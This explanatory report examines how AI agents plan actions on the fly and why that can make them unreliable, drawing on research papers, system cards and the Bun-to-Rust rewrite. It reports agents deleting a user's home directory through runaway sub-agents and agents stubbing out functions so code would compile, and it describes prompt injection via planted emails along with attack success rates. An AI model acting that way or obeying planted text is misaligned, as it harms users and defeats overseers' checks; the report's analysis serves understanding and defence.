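# On-the-fly planning by AI agents and the limits of its reliability

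## How does an agent turn a prompt into actions?

An AI agent is a language model connected to software tools and run in a loop. A language model on its own takes in text and produces more text, but with tools it can also search an inbox, change a file or book a room. People use agents to write and repair software, operate websites, and handle tasks involving email, calendars and bank accounts.

To carry out a request, an agent needs a plan, which is the sequence of actions it intends or carries out, whether it writes the sequence down first or picks each action as it goes. Most current agents plan on the fly, meaning that they make the plan after the user's prompt arrives and execute it at once, without testing it. *Engineering Robustness into Personal Agents with the AI Workflow Store* (Geambasu, Raykova and colleagues, 2026), a position paper from Columbia University and Google, argues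 that on-the-fly planning skips the design, testing and staged release that make ordinary software dependable. Its criticism concerns both reliability (how dependably an agent does a task right over repeated runs in ordinary conditions) and security (how dependably it does so under attack), which it together calls "robustness". Outside the paper, "robustness" has a narrower meaning, which is how well performance holds when the wording, the tools or the data change.

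### The loop

A language model acts by writing tool calls, which are short pieces of structured text that name a function and give its arguments, such as a mail search for messages from Bob. The model "never runs anything on its own," according to *How tool use works*, Anthropic's guide for developers who build on its Claude models. An ordinary program around the model, called the harness, reads the call, runs the function and returns the result. The harness also enforces permissions and keeps the context, which is everything the model reads at each step: the prompt, any standing instructions, descriptions of the tools, and the results so far.

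Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the inside of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Before the user's message goes in, the harness has already filled the context with a list of tools, the rules on which folders the agent may write to, the user's saved instructions and the name of the current folder. The model then produces either a message for the user or a tool call. If it is a tool call, the harness runs it, adds the output to the end of the text and sends the whole lot back to the model. In pseudocode (close to a listing that Geambasu and colleagues give for a plain agent):

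```
context = instructions + tool descriptions + user's prompt
repeat:
    output = model(context)              # choose the next step
    if output contains no tool call:
        show output to the user; stop    # end of the turn
    result = run(output.tool_call)       # the harness acts
    context = context + output + result
```

A turn runs from the user's message until the agent stops, and Bolin mentions that a single turn could include hundreds of tool calls. Codex sends the whole conversation with each request to the model, and the server keeps no memory of it, so the agent's only information about the job is the text in its context. The context has a size limit, and near that limit the harness replaces the history with a shorter version. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, which documents that company's coding agent, warns that instructions from early in the conversation can get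 lost when this happens, so a rule the user typed at the start may be missing when the model picks its eightieth action.

The loop ends when the model's output contains no tool call, even if the task is unfinished. The final message may report success or ask the user a question. According to Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, Claude ends such turns when it judges that the task is complete or that it needs more context. Builders often cap the number of rounds, but this only limits how long a wrong plan can run.

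The pseudocode executes each action without checking it first. Real products usually add a check. Claude Code, for instance, has a mode in which a classifier reviews most actions and blocks the risky ones. *AI Agent Systems* (Xu, 2026), a survey of agent designs, adds a step to the loop in which a verifier must pass the proposed action before the harness runs it. A verifier is anything that judges a plan, an action or a result, such as a test, a rule, a solver or another model. These checks help, but when an agent plans one step at a time, they can cover only the next action because the rest of the plan does not exist yet.

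The actions that matter most are those with side effects, meaning changes that persist outside the context, such as an email sent, a file written or a record updated. A payment to the wrong account is more serious than a search that returns the wrong messages, which only wastes a little time.

### Three ways of planning inside it

An agent can choose its actions one step at a time, a pattern that goes back to *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022). At step t the agent has a context cₜ = (o₁, a₁, …, oₜ), which contains the observations and actions so far, and a policy π(aₜ | cₜ) that gives the probability of each possible next action. *ReAct* enlarged the set of actions from A to A ∪ L, where L is the space of language. An action from L, called a "thought", does nothing to the outside world and brings back no observation. It is only added to the context, where a thought such as "the first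 search found nothing, try the surname" can influence the next real action.

The ReAct paper tested its method on one large model, PaLM-540B, with a few worked examples in the prompt. On ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, ReAct's success rate was 34 percentage points higher than that of methods trained with imitation and reinforcement learning. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, it was 10 points higher. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that need facts from several Wikipedia pages, ReAct scored 27.4%, slightly below the 29.4% for reasoning without actions. In a hand-labelled sample of failures, invented facts accounted for 56% of the failures of reasoning alone and none of ReAct's. But reasoning errors accounted for 47% of ReAct's failures, compared with 16% for reasoning alone, and these included runs where the model got stuck repeating the same thoughts and actions.

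Researchers dispute whether the thoughts explain the agent's performance. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) varied the prompts and traced performance on tasks such as ALFWorld to how closely the worked examples resembled the task, not to the interleaving of thoughts with actions. Swapping in synonyms was enough to disrupt the results. This is a serious objection to the 2022 explanation, but it applies less to current products, whose models no longer depend on a few examples in the prompt. Anthropic, for example, trains Claude on thousands of successful runs with its standard tools. Whichever explanation is right, agents still act, look at the result, and choose the next action.

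Some agents write a list of steps before they act. In *Plan-and-Act* (2025), a planner model turns the request into high-level steps, and an executor model turns each step into concrete actions. For "Follow the top contributor of this GitHub project", the planner produces two steps: go to the Contributors section, then identify and follow the top contributor. The executor uses the page's HTML to turn the first step into a click. Some systems follow the original list to the end, while others revise the remaining steps after each result. Codex has a lighter version, in which the model records and changes its own list with a built-in tool called `update_plan`.

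Agents often depart from the plans they write. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had three fairly small models write a plan and then gave it to a standard ReAct loop. A run counted as following the plan if every checkable step happened in the declared order, with extra actions allowed in between. Depending on the model and the benchmark, 12% to 68% of runs passed. Longer plans were much less likely to be followed. On ALFWorld, one of the models, Gemma-4-26B, followed half of its plans of four or five steps and about 5% of those with six or seven.

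Oota and colleagues got better results from executors that enforce the chosen structure. On ALFWorld the success rate went up from 48% to 92%. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, the gain was smaller, from 36% to 44%. Departing from a plan can still be sensible if the first search shows that the plan was wrong. The pattern that did best on ALFWorld runs several candidate plans and keeps the most promising outcome, which is possible in a game but not when each attempt books a real hotel.

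An agent can write a short script for a single request, which the harness then runs. *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents* (2024) is an early description of this approach. Under its instructions, a model that acts in JSON (a plain text format for structured data) may call only one tool at a time, while a model that acts in Python may use loops and conditions, so it can handle forty messages in one action. Anthropic's *Programmatic tool calling* describes a current product version, in which the script filters the data before any of it reaches the context. This saves time and reduces the amount of text the model has to process.

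Programs also seem to work better than lists. *Baya*, the system in *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026), originally turned each web task into a JSON plan that listed the calls, their order and their dependencies. It was later changed to generate Python instead, and its average success rate across four test sites rose from 66.9% to 82.4% with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The gains were larger on the shopping sites, where tasks involve paging through results and filtering or ranking them, which is easy to express in a program. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (2026) says single JSON calls are still the dominant interface in deployed agents, but it offers thin evidence for this.

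### Why all three are on the fly

A script that an agent writes in response to a prompt is untested when it first runs, even though it looks much more like ordinary software than a chain of improvised steps does. Geambasu and colleagues give an example for the prompt "Book the Airbnb hotel that Bob recommended in his recent email". The script searches the inbox for messages from Bob that mention Airbnb, has a model extract the listing and the dates, and makes the booking. The code is tidy and catches errors, but nobody has tried the extraction prompt on any email, and the script doesn't check that the search found the right Bob. Its first run makes the real booking, as would the first run of a list of steps or of steps chosen one at a time.

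A workflow is a procedure fixed before the request arrives. It may call a model at set points, for example to extract a date from an email. According to Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, predefined code paths direct the models and tools in a workflow, whereas in an agent the model directs its own process. Cao (2026), in *Agentic Software*, a position paper by a company author, makes a similar distinction based on timing. The decision rules of ordinary software all exist before it receives any input, whereas an agent's are created while it runs.

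A Python script that an agent writes during on-the-fly planning can become a workflow if somebody tests and fixes it. Skills are harder to classify. They are stored instructions, sometimes with code, that an agent reads and then carries out in its own way. Because the agent still has to work out its actions when it uses a skill, Geambasu and colleagues count written skills as a flexible form of workflow, and the least dependable one.

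### One request, traced

Take a harmless errand: "Find the meeting times in last week's emails and add them to my calendar." The tools for it exist. Google runs servers through which agents can search Gmail, list calendar events and schedule meetings. Suppose that three emails mention a meeting and one of the meetings is already in the calendar. A step-by-step agent might then go through the loop like this (the run is invented, but typical in shape):

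| Model call | Output of the model | Tool calls | Side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search last week's mail for meetings | 1 | None |
| 2 | Open the three messages found | 3 | None |
| 3 | List calendar events on those days | 1 | None |
| 4 | Create the two missing events | 2 | **First change** |
| 5 | "I added two meetings" | 0 | None |

The errand takes five model calls and seven tool calls, and the sixth tool call is the first that changes anything. Until then, the user could stop the agent without losing anything. But the mistake that spoils the errand may well happen earlier. If the model takes "Thursday" in a forwarded message to mean this week's Thursday, the error does no harm until model call 4 writes it into the calendar. The emails are also a risk because their text enters the same context as the user's instructions. In an attack called prompt injection, someone plants text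 in such material in the hope that the agent will take it for an instruction.

If the agent made a list first, it would need one more model call at the start, and the list could include little more than "search, read, check, add", because the agent wouldn't have opened the emails yet. If it wrote a script instead, the script could search, read the emails and add the events in a single run. The script would then add the first event to the calendar before the model that wrote it had any of the emails in its context.

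A harness can pause before the first change only if it can recognise which actions change something. Model Context Protocol (2026), the project behind a common standard for connecting agents to tools, describes labels that mark a tool as read-only or destructive. The cautious default is to assume that an unlabelled tool may change or destroy something. But the labels are only hints supplied with the tool, and a harness that relies on a wrong "read-only" label will let the change through.

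### Which products work this way

Coding agents work in a loop of request, execution and result, according to their makers. Bolin calls the loop the core logic of Codex. Anthropic's example for Claude Code is a request to fix failing tests, for which the agent might run the tests, read the errors, find and read the relevant files, edit them and run the tests again. Anthropic also offers the same loop as a kit for other companies' applications. Browser agents differ mainly in their tools. Claude Code can control a browser through an extension, Claude in Chrome. Anthropic also publishes standard tools for controlling a browser or a whole desktop, which use the same loop.

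Geambasu and colleagues name Google's Gemini agent, OpenAI's ChatGPT agent and OpenClaw as examples of personal agents that follow the on-the-fly pattern. They direct their criticism at personal agents and grant that coding and enterprise agents typically already work within the kind of engineering process they want, though people still drive most of it. A coding agent can often run a project's tests before anyone uses the change, but the calendar errand has no test suite and is first tried on the user's own calendar.

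## Why would planning on the fly make an agent unreliable?

The calendar errand has no test suite because nobody knew in advance that this user would want these services joined in this way. Geambasu and colleagues build their argument on requests of that kind. Step by step, it goes like this:

1. A request that spans several services, such as an inbox and a booking site, needs a new piece of software integration, even if nobody ever sees it as a program.
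2. Integrations become dependable through a process. People gather requirements, design and build the thing, test it, attack it, and release it to a small group before everyone else gets it. This takes weeks.
3. An on-the-fly agent has seconds or minutes for the job, and often a budget of pennies, so it skips the process.
4. Nothing else in the loop does the same work.
5. Users therefore get an untested prototype that acts on their real accounts, and they should expect it to fail more often than engineered software does.

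Bugs can arise when an agent combines tools, even if each tool works well on its own. The makers of the mail search and the booking tool have presumably tested both. But the search can correctly return a whole email thread, the booking tool can correctly accept any valid dates, and the agent can still book the week that Bob suggested first and withdrew two messages later.

The claim that the process takes weeks fits what engineers report. For *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?*, Lyu, Williams and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 people at 12 organisations who build agents for software engineering, and surveyed 80 more. Sixteen of the 20 said that coding agents had sped up their own implementation work. Gathering requirements, coordinating with other teams and deploying the result still took about as much effort as before. One of them said that writing code "isn't the slow bit, it never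 was". So an agent that writes a booking script in a few seconds speeds up a part of the process that was already quick.

The boldest claim Geambasu and colleagues make is that nothing else in the loop can replace the process. They apply it to any model, "however capable", because they hold that reliability and security come from rigorous process and never from a single component or mind. A good human assistant seems to be a counterexample. He books a hotel from a friend's email without a test plan or a staged release, and he usually gets it right because he knows which Bob the friend means and asks when the dates look odd. If a model became that good at the errand, its untested plan would be good enough too. The argument gives a reason to expect trouble from on-the-fly planning, but how much depends on how good the model is, which can only be settled by measurement.

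### One booking, three designs

Geambasu and colleagues work through the request to book Bob's Airbnb three times, with a different design each time.

In the plain loop, the agent has access to the inbox, a booking tool, and every other tool the user has connected for other jobs. It searches for Bob's message, picks out the location, the dates and the listing, and calls the booking tool. According to the paper, this works well in most cases. But even without an attacker, the agent may pick the wrong Bob, choose the wrong one of two recommendations, or mix up dates from different messages in a thread. These errors are hard to spot because the booking site will confirm a valid booking even if it is for the wrong week.

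An attacker can do more damage when the agent has access to more than the two tools this errand needs. Anyone can send the user an email, and the agent may open it during its search. A prompt injection in that email could redirect the agent to book a different property, and the extra tools could also let it forward the inbox to a stranger, transfer money or delete files.

The second design is the script described earlier, which a model writes before the agent has read any email. Systems such as CaMeL and Conseca similarly generate code or a policy from the user's prompt to limit what the agent may do. This is an improvement because an email can't add a bank transfer to a script that doesn't include one. But an email can still change the details of the booking, since someone pretending to be Bob could supply the listing.

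The script also has to specify what the job needs before anyone has read the email. Suppose Bob's message says only "details here" and links to a document in Google Drive. A script without a Drive step fails, and these systems can't grant the access afterwards. A script that allowed Drive from the start would give every booking request access to files that most requests don't need.

A team might arrive at the third design if it had time to think about threats and try alternatives. A model checks whether each incoming email recommends somewhere to stay. If one does, a model extracts the location, dates and web address, and ordinary code compares the address with a list of trusted booking sites. If the address is on the list, the mail program shows a link reading "Book this Recommendation", much like Gmail's "Add to Calendar", and nothing is booked until the user clicks it.

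The user, who knows Bob, now chooses the email, so the agent no longer has to search an inbox full of messages from strangers. If a planted instruction fools the classifier, the result is a link in the wrong place. The model may still extract the wrong dates, and a trusted site can still carry a bad listing. But the extraction prompt is the same for everybody, so developers can test it on thousands of emails and fix it when it fails.

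| | Plain loop | Script for the request | Button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who or what picks the email | The model | A search query | The user |
| When the steps become fixed | One at a time, during the run | After the prompt, before any email is read | Before any request |
| What a planted instruction can affect | Any connected tool | The details of the booking | Where a link appears and what it contains |
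| What the user loses | Little flexibility | Details kept in an unexpected place | Untrusted sites, and asking in plain words |

The button covers only the sites on the list, and only recommendations that arrive by email. The user still has to find the message and click, which is most of the work he hoped to hand over. Someone has to build the feature before anyone needs it, and a model has to read every incoming email in case one mentions a hotel. Geambasu and colleagues don't claim that the button is the right design, and they say it is unclear how people would cope as such links pile up in their email. They argue that nobody can know which design is right until someone builds several and compares them in use, which a single run of the loop can't do.

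The example is weaker evidence that *testing* makes the difference. Most of the button's advantage comes from doing less and leaving the choice to the user. An on-the-fly agent would get some of the same benefit, with no engineering for this particular errand, if it stopped before paying and showed the listing, the dates and Bob's full address.

### The attacker gets more tries

In their acknowledgements, Geambasu and colleagues credit Adria Gascon with pointing out an asymmetry between attackers and on-the-fly agents. An attacker can test an email on their own copy of the product and reword it until it works. The plan the agent is following when it reads the email is only a few seconds old, and nobody has tried to break it. With ordinary software, defenders can also attack the program before release and patch it afterwards.

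Repeated attempts raise the chance of succeeding at least once, even when each attempt is unlikely to succeed. If every attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. If p is 3%, the chance of at least one success in fifteen attempts is more than a third.

Measured figures rise in the same way, though less steeply. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 (a system card is a developer's report on the tests of a new model), Anthropic gives results on a benchmark that the security firm Gray Swan built with British and American government institutes and several AI developers. It contains 1,130 prompt injections, which try to make an agent do something irreversible, such as leak private data or make a payment. The last column below applies the formula to the single-attempt figure:

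| Model | 1 attempt | 15 attempts | 15 attempts, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% | 7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% | 38% |

The measured figures would fall below the formula if the successes were concentrated in a few weak scenarios. A separate test of coding agents shows clear concentration of this kind. An automated attacker, trained on the same 40 scenarios against earlier models, made 200 attempts at each one. Only 0.56% of its attempts against Opus 5 succeeded, but it succeeded at least once in 13 of the 40 scenarios. The second figure matters more if an attacker can search for the weak scenarios.

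The comparison between companies is rough, since Anthropic tested its own models without added safeguards but reached the others through their public services, which may have them. Anthropic also warns that its adaptive tests overstate how well real attackers would do, because real attackers usually don't know exactly what they are attacking and risk detection each time they try. This is only partly reassuring, because Anthropic points out in the same document that a single text planted on a public page can compromise any agent that reads it. An attacker can therefore spread attempts over thousands of users without targeting anyone twice.

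Defenders also iterate, mostly by improving the model and the product. In tests of a browser agent with extended thinking on and no added safeguards, professional testers' attacks succeeded in 31.5% of attempts against Opus 4.8 and 3.7% against Opus 5. With the product's strongest safeguards on, no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in any of the 129 scenarios. Safeguards can also improve without a change to the model. Anthropic reported that new safeguards for its Chrome extension cut the success rate of a mixed attack on the older Opus 4.5 from 7.6% to 1.4%.

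Resistance to prompt injection has improved quickly over 2026. In February, VentureBeat reported from the system card for Claude Opus 4.6 that, without safeguards, attacks on an agent controlling a screen succeeded 17.8% of the time on a single attempt and 78.6% of the time by the 200th. In July, an adaptive attacker succeeded in one of 14 screen-control scenarios with Opus 5, although the two sets of tests may differ. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, released in September, reports that the model performed similarly to or better than Opus 5 on every prompt injection test it includes, but refused malicious requests less often than the other models compared.

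So the agent's defences have been through many rounds of testing and fixing, but nobody has tested the individual plan. General defences work best against general tricks, such as hidden text that orders the agent to forward an inbox. An email from a false Bob who recommends a real listing contains no order, so a filter that looks for planted instructions would miss it. Somebody attacking a hotel-booking feature before its release would probably think of the false Bob on the first afternoon. Prompt injection in general may also never be fully solved, as OpenAI admitted in December 2025, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

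### What the paper shows, and for which agents

Geambasu and colleagues propose two hypotheses but ran no experiment, such as building the three booking designs and counting their failures. The first hypothesis is that AI-driven software engineering, given enough time and money, can produce workflows that make agents more reliable and secure than operating purely on the fly. The second is that reuse across many users can pay for that engineering, which is the idea behind the workflow store in the paper's title. The first hypothesis is very close to the argument's conclusion, so the paper explains why that conclusion is plausible but leaves the testing to others.

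The first hypothesis may be hard to satisfy, as the paper acknowledges. Coding agents can already carry out some engineering steps with human supervision, but the paper describes coming up with unusual designs (such as a button in the mail program) and adversarial testing as particularly difficult to automate. An automated tester can only use attacks that it can invent or look up. If it has only a few, the finished workflow will resist those and may be no safer than a plan made on the spot.

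The paper concedes that coding agents already go through much of the process it recommends, and interviews by Lyu and colleagues support this. Their interviewees described a repeating cycle of requirements, evaluation, construction, deployment and user feedback, with closed trial releases and A/B tests (which compare versions by giving them to different users) along the way. In the survey, 91% of respondents agreed with that description.

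A coding agent's work is often checked too. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) describes how developers wrap the agent's loop in a reusable specification with a goal, a step that actually verifies the result, and a rule for stopping. The agent still improvises within these limits, but the run has to end in a named state such as "success", "blocked" or "stalled", so that an error can't be mistaken for a finished job.

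Given that concession, improvising a plan seems acceptable when something checks the product before it has consequences, and risky when carrying out the plan has consequences of its own. Coding agents can fall into the risky case too. One of Lyu's interviewees described a run in which an agent started several thousand sub-agents, which lost track of their instructions and deleted the user's home directory. Testing the finished code would not have prevented this, because the damage happened before the code was finished.

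### Objections and replies

Developers test their agents before release, but not each new plan an agent makes. One of Lyu's interviewees expects people to come to trust agents as they trust compilers, without checking the machine code a compiler produces for every program. A compiler, however, works to an exact specification of what its output must do. Geambasu and colleagues reply that the only true specification of a language model is to turn input tokens (small pieces of text) into output tokens.

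Tests of an agent therefore cover only a sample of tasks, and it's hard to say how much the results prove. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) give three reasons in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*. Many requests have several acceptable answers, so a tester can't compare the output with a single correct one. The same test may pass on one run and fail on the next. And while testers of ordinary code can judge whether a set of tests is large or varied enough by counting the lines and branches it exercises, there is no accepted measure for agents.

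Eighteen of the 20 builders Lyu interviewed said they had no reliable way to tell whether their agent's output was good, and one reported different scores from two runs of the same set-up. Test results can also go out of date even if the builder changes nothing, because the company that supplies the model may update it and change how the agent plans and uses tools.

Testing the agent is still very useful. If an agent succeeds on 95 of 100 representative errands, it will probably succeed on the next one, even though its plan for that errand is new. But the user can't tell from this whether the agent will fail on his particular request, whereas a trial run of the actual plan might show him.

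Another objection is that an agent in a loop looks at each result before it chooses the next action, which is a check that a fixed plan lacks. *The Curious Case of Planning for Unreliable Agents*, by Daneshi, Patra and colleagues, gives the example of travel booking, where an agent has to see which flights are available before it can decide which one to book. In the paper's demonstration, a conventional planning program sets the overall sequence of a trip and agents make the individual bookings. A monitor examines the state of the trip after each booking and triggers a new plan if, say, two bookings clash in time. A script that ignored the clash would produce an impossible trip. Huo and colleagues also cite a study of 10,000 runs by programming agents in which a poorly specified plan did more damage than no plan.

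This objection is right about rigid plans, but it has less force against engineered workflows, which can also check results and branch. The trusted-site check in the button design is a small example. Observation also helps only when the mistake is visible. A clash between two flights shows up in the data, but a booking for the wrong Bob's hotel returns the same confirmation as the right one. Huo and colleagues note that a wrong decision at step 7 of a long run may become visible only at step 50. Daneshi's design also catches mistakes late, because the monitor checks a booking after it has gone through. With a real airline, the agent would then have a ticket to cancel.

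Geambasu and colleagues call ordinary software "far from flawless" and treat its rate of failures and break-ins as the minimum standard for agents. They give no figure for that rate or for personal agents' failure rate, so their paper can't show how far agents fall short of the standard, or even that all of them do.

But when a fixed program fails, a developer can usually run it again with the same input, find the fault and repair it for everyone. Huo and colleagues describe how a developer may be unable to tell whether an agent failed because of a real defect, an unlucky run or something in its environment. The failed plan may also never recur, in which case correcting it would help nobody.

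The paper's history of the web only partly supports its case against on-the-fly planning. Two decades ago, websites crashed often and suffered SQL injections (attacks that smuggle database commands into a program's input). The paper credits the improvement to both disciplined process and robust frameworks, and a framework protects even a program written in a hurry and barely tested. A better harness might do the same for on-the-fly plans by blocking the worst actions, whatever the plan is. It wouldn't make the agent book the right hotel, but it could stop the agent from deleting all the user's email while booking one.

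Finally, many requests are easy to repeat. If an agent summarises the wrong article, the user can ask again, and weeks of engineering to prevent this would be absurd. The paper doesn't really dispute this, since it focuses on high-stakes uses that people may stumble into without realising. The objection seems correct to me for a large share of everyday requests, and I suspect most users would agree.

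Repeating a failed task is easy only if the user notices the failure and the first attempt had no lasting effects. A meeting that the agent overlooked looks the same in the calendar as one that never existed, and a guest may learn only at the hotel's front desk that the agent booked the wrong dates. Huo and colleagues advise organisations to decide in advance which of an agent's decisions need a person's approval, which need a review afterwards, and which need neither. Users of personal agents rarely do this. They type "find me a hotel" and "book me a hotel" into the same box, and the agent plans and acts on both in the same way unless the harness treats them differently.

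## How long do agents take, and does that leave time for tests?

Geambasu and colleagues assume that an on-the-fly agent has seconds or minutes for a job, and often a budget of pennies. Most measured runs do take only seconds or minutes, so an agent could rehearse its plan once and still finish within a few minutes. A shortage of time therefore can't fully explain why agents skip tests.

### How long a run lasts

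Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how long turns last in real use of Claude Code. A turn runs from when Claude starts work on a message until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds over several months. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell slightly. Anthropic suggests that a larger and more varied set of users may have changed the mix of work, since the number of users doubled between January and mid-February, and that people may have returned from holiday projects to narrower tasks at their jobs.

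These figures are from early 2026 and cover one company's product, which people use mostly for programming. A short turn may also mean that the agent worked quickly or that several sub-agents shared the work. Running time is different from the "time horizons" published by the research organisation METR, which express how long a task would take a person.

*CUA-SPEEDRUN* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026) covers newer models and other makers. It timed agents that operate a desktop computer through screenshots, mouse and keyboard. Every agent ran on the same kind of virtual machine, and the times exclude setting up the task and checking the result. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at its low reasoning setting, averaged 89.5 seconds per task on 50 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary desktop jobs. It averaged 5.9 batches of actions per task, and each batch could include several clicks and keystrokes.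 The benchmark's published time for people is 112 seconds, though on a larger set of tasks.

| Model and reasoning setting | Benchmark | Mean time | Model cost per task | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, low | OSWorld | 1.4 min | $0.39 | 87.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra, low | OSWorld | 1.5 min | $0.53 | 90.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low | OSWorld | 2.1 min | $0.11 | 91.6% |
| Kimi K3, max | OSWorld | 7.4 min | $0.50 | 89.6% |
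| GPT-6 Astra, medium | MyPCBench | 8.3 min | $4.33 | 88.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra, high | OSWorld 2.0 | 15 min | $7.39 | 75.0% |
| Claude Opus 5, low | OSWorld 2.0 | 23 min | $10.01 | 52.1% |

MyPCBench tests personalised computer use, so it is the closest of the three to the errands Geambasu and colleagues have in mind. Astra needed about eight minutes and four dollars per task. "Seconds or minutes" therefore fairly describes the time, but "pennies" fits only short tasks.

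The model accounts for most of the time in a short desktop run. Of Astra's 89.5 seconds, 75.7 went on model requests and the agent's own processing, 12.7 on carrying out actions and returning screenshots, and 1.1 on waits the agent requested. Much of the 12.7 seconds probably comes from the fixed two-second pause that the standard software makes after an action so the screen can update. When Aggarwal and colleagues removed such delays, the average run became longer, at 99 seconds, because the agent received screenshots before the program had responded to its last click and took extra steps.

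Slow tools matter more in command-line work, where a faster model would barely shorten a run that spends an hour waiting for one command. *AOSPEC* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) replayed recorded runs on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, and estimated the model's time by assuming 10 milliseconds per token. The median run took 229 seconds, but the slowest 1% took more than two hours. Only 17% of tool calls lasted a second or longer, but they accounted for 97% of total tool time.

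### What a test would add

Suppose that a run takes time T and that a rehearsal takes as long as the real thing. If the agent rehearses n times, with up to k rehearsals going on at once in separate copies, the user waits

T × (1 + ⌈n/k⌉),

where ⌈n/k⌉ is n/k rounded up. The model cost is multiplied by 1 + n, however many rehearsals run side by side. For the median Claude Code turn and Astra's average OSWorld task, that gives:

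| Tests before the real run | 45-second turn | 89.5-second desktop task | Model cost of the desktop task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45 s | 1.5 min | $0.53 |
| One rehearsal | 1.5 min | 3 min | $1.06 |
| Three rehearsals in a row | 3 min | 6 min | $2.12 |
| Twenty test cases in a row | 16 min | 31 min | $11.15 |
| Twenty test cases at once | 1.5 min | 3 min | $11.15 |

Preparing the copies and judging the results would add to these figures, and the judging may need a model. A failed rehearsal also takes more time and money than a successful one, because the agent has to change the plan and try again. Extra copies can't shorten that cycle, because each correction depends on the previous result. For a long task at $7.39 and 15 minutes a run, twenty test cases in a row would take about five hours and bring the bill to $155.

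A single rehearsal might still be very informative. Aggarwal and colleagues ran Astra five times on the same 50 OSWorld tasks, and on 48 of them its score was identical every time. On those tasks, one rehearsal would have predicted the next run's score, and more rehearsals would have added nothing. But the prediction relies on the benchmark's checker, which tests for the correct end state. A hotel errand has no such checker, so a rehearsal that picked the wrong Bob's hotel would look like a success.

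Some tests depend on other people, so a faster model doesn't shorten them. Staged release, for example, works because many users try a feature while the damage is still small. Suppose a booking feature fails for one request in a hundred. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, its developers need about 300 bookings, because 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95. A popular service might collect them in an hour, but one user who books five hotels a year would need 60 years. A plan made for a single request can't have a staged release, because nobody else will use it.

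### Who sets the time limit

Current models could probably work for longer than they do. In Anthropic's data, the longest turns grew steadily, without jumps when new models came out, and Anthropic concludes that existing models can handle more independence than people give them. The evidence is indirect, since the users and their tasks were changing too. Still, if the models' abilities had limited the longest turns, each new release should have produced a visible jump.

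Users' patience has some effect on how long agents run. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by cause, and in 17% of them the user stepped in because Claude was slow, had hung or was doing too much. Impatience alone must account for less than that. Users also let some turns run for 45 minutes, so they seem willing to wait when the job is worth it.

Aggarwal and colleagues call time and price a key barrier to wider use of desktop agents. They advise builders to cut the number of steps and to send actions in batches when the screenshots in between are unnecessary. When they limited Astra, at its highest reasoning setting, to one action at a time, its average time rose from 127 to 183 seconds and its score stayed at 91.6%. The extra screenshots might still help on a live account, because an agent that sends five clicks together can't react if the second one opens the wrong booking.

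Product design can change the running time as much as the choice of model does. With GPT-5.6 Luna at low effort, OpenAI's Codex harness took 145 seconds per task and a plain harness took 74, but Codex raised the score from 61.8% to 75.6%. At medium and high effort, Codex was slower and less accurate than the plain harness, so extra time doesn't reliably improve results. A lower effort setting can also make an agent slower. Gemini 3 Flash Preview averaged 492 seconds at low effort and 268 at medium, because at low effort it kept repeating actions that had already failed.

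The time limit is therefore largely a choice by builders and users, and it seems a poor one for expensive errands. If a rehearsal could detect a hotel booking in the wrong week, avoiding that mistake would be well worth an extra minute and a half and 53 cents.

### Eleven days on one job

Some agents already run for days and test their work as they go. Bun runs JavaScript outside a web browser, and its command-line tool gets more than 22 million downloads a month. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, had Claude Code translate it from the programming language Zig into Rust, whose compiler rejects many of the memory errors that had been making Bun crash. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how one engineer and up to 64 agents at a time translated 535,496 lines of Zig in 11 days. Sumner puts the cost at about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices and thinks the job would have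 taken three engineers a year by hand. He discloses that he works for Anthropic, which makes Claude Code and bought Bun in December 2025, so this is a company's account of its own product.

Sumner first spent about three hours working out with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, and Claude wrote the result up as a guide. He then tried the translation process on three of the 1,448 files. For each file, one agent wrote the translation, two others looked for faults in it, and a fourth made the corrections. The two reviewers saw only the changed code, not the first agent's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong.

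He ran about 50 such loops, each for a different stage of the job, and calls them workflows. They only partly fit this report's meaning of the word. Each loop fixed the order of the steps before an agent saw a particular file, but Sumner and Claude wrote and revised the loops during the project. He spent most of the 11 days reading the loops' output and having Claude change any loop that produced bad code.

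Writing the code took only a small part of that time. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* puts the translation at about two days, after which nothing worked. The agents then had to fix about 16,000 compiler errors, get the program to start, and repair whatever the tests showed was broken. Two days after the first run on Bun's shared test servers, the number of failing test files had dropped from 972 to 23. Sumner merged the new code into the main version on 14 May, once every test passed on every platform.

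The existing test suite made this possible. It was written in TypeScript, so it didn't depend on the language of Bun itself, and the same tests could be run on both the old program and the new one. The suite makes more than a million checks on each platform, and Sumner says that nobody skipped or deleted a test to get the port through. The agents needed these tests. When their task was to get the code to compile, they began replacing troublesome functions with empty stand-ins, which can compile but will usually fail a test of what the function is supposed to do. Sumner had to tighten the reviewers' instructions in response.

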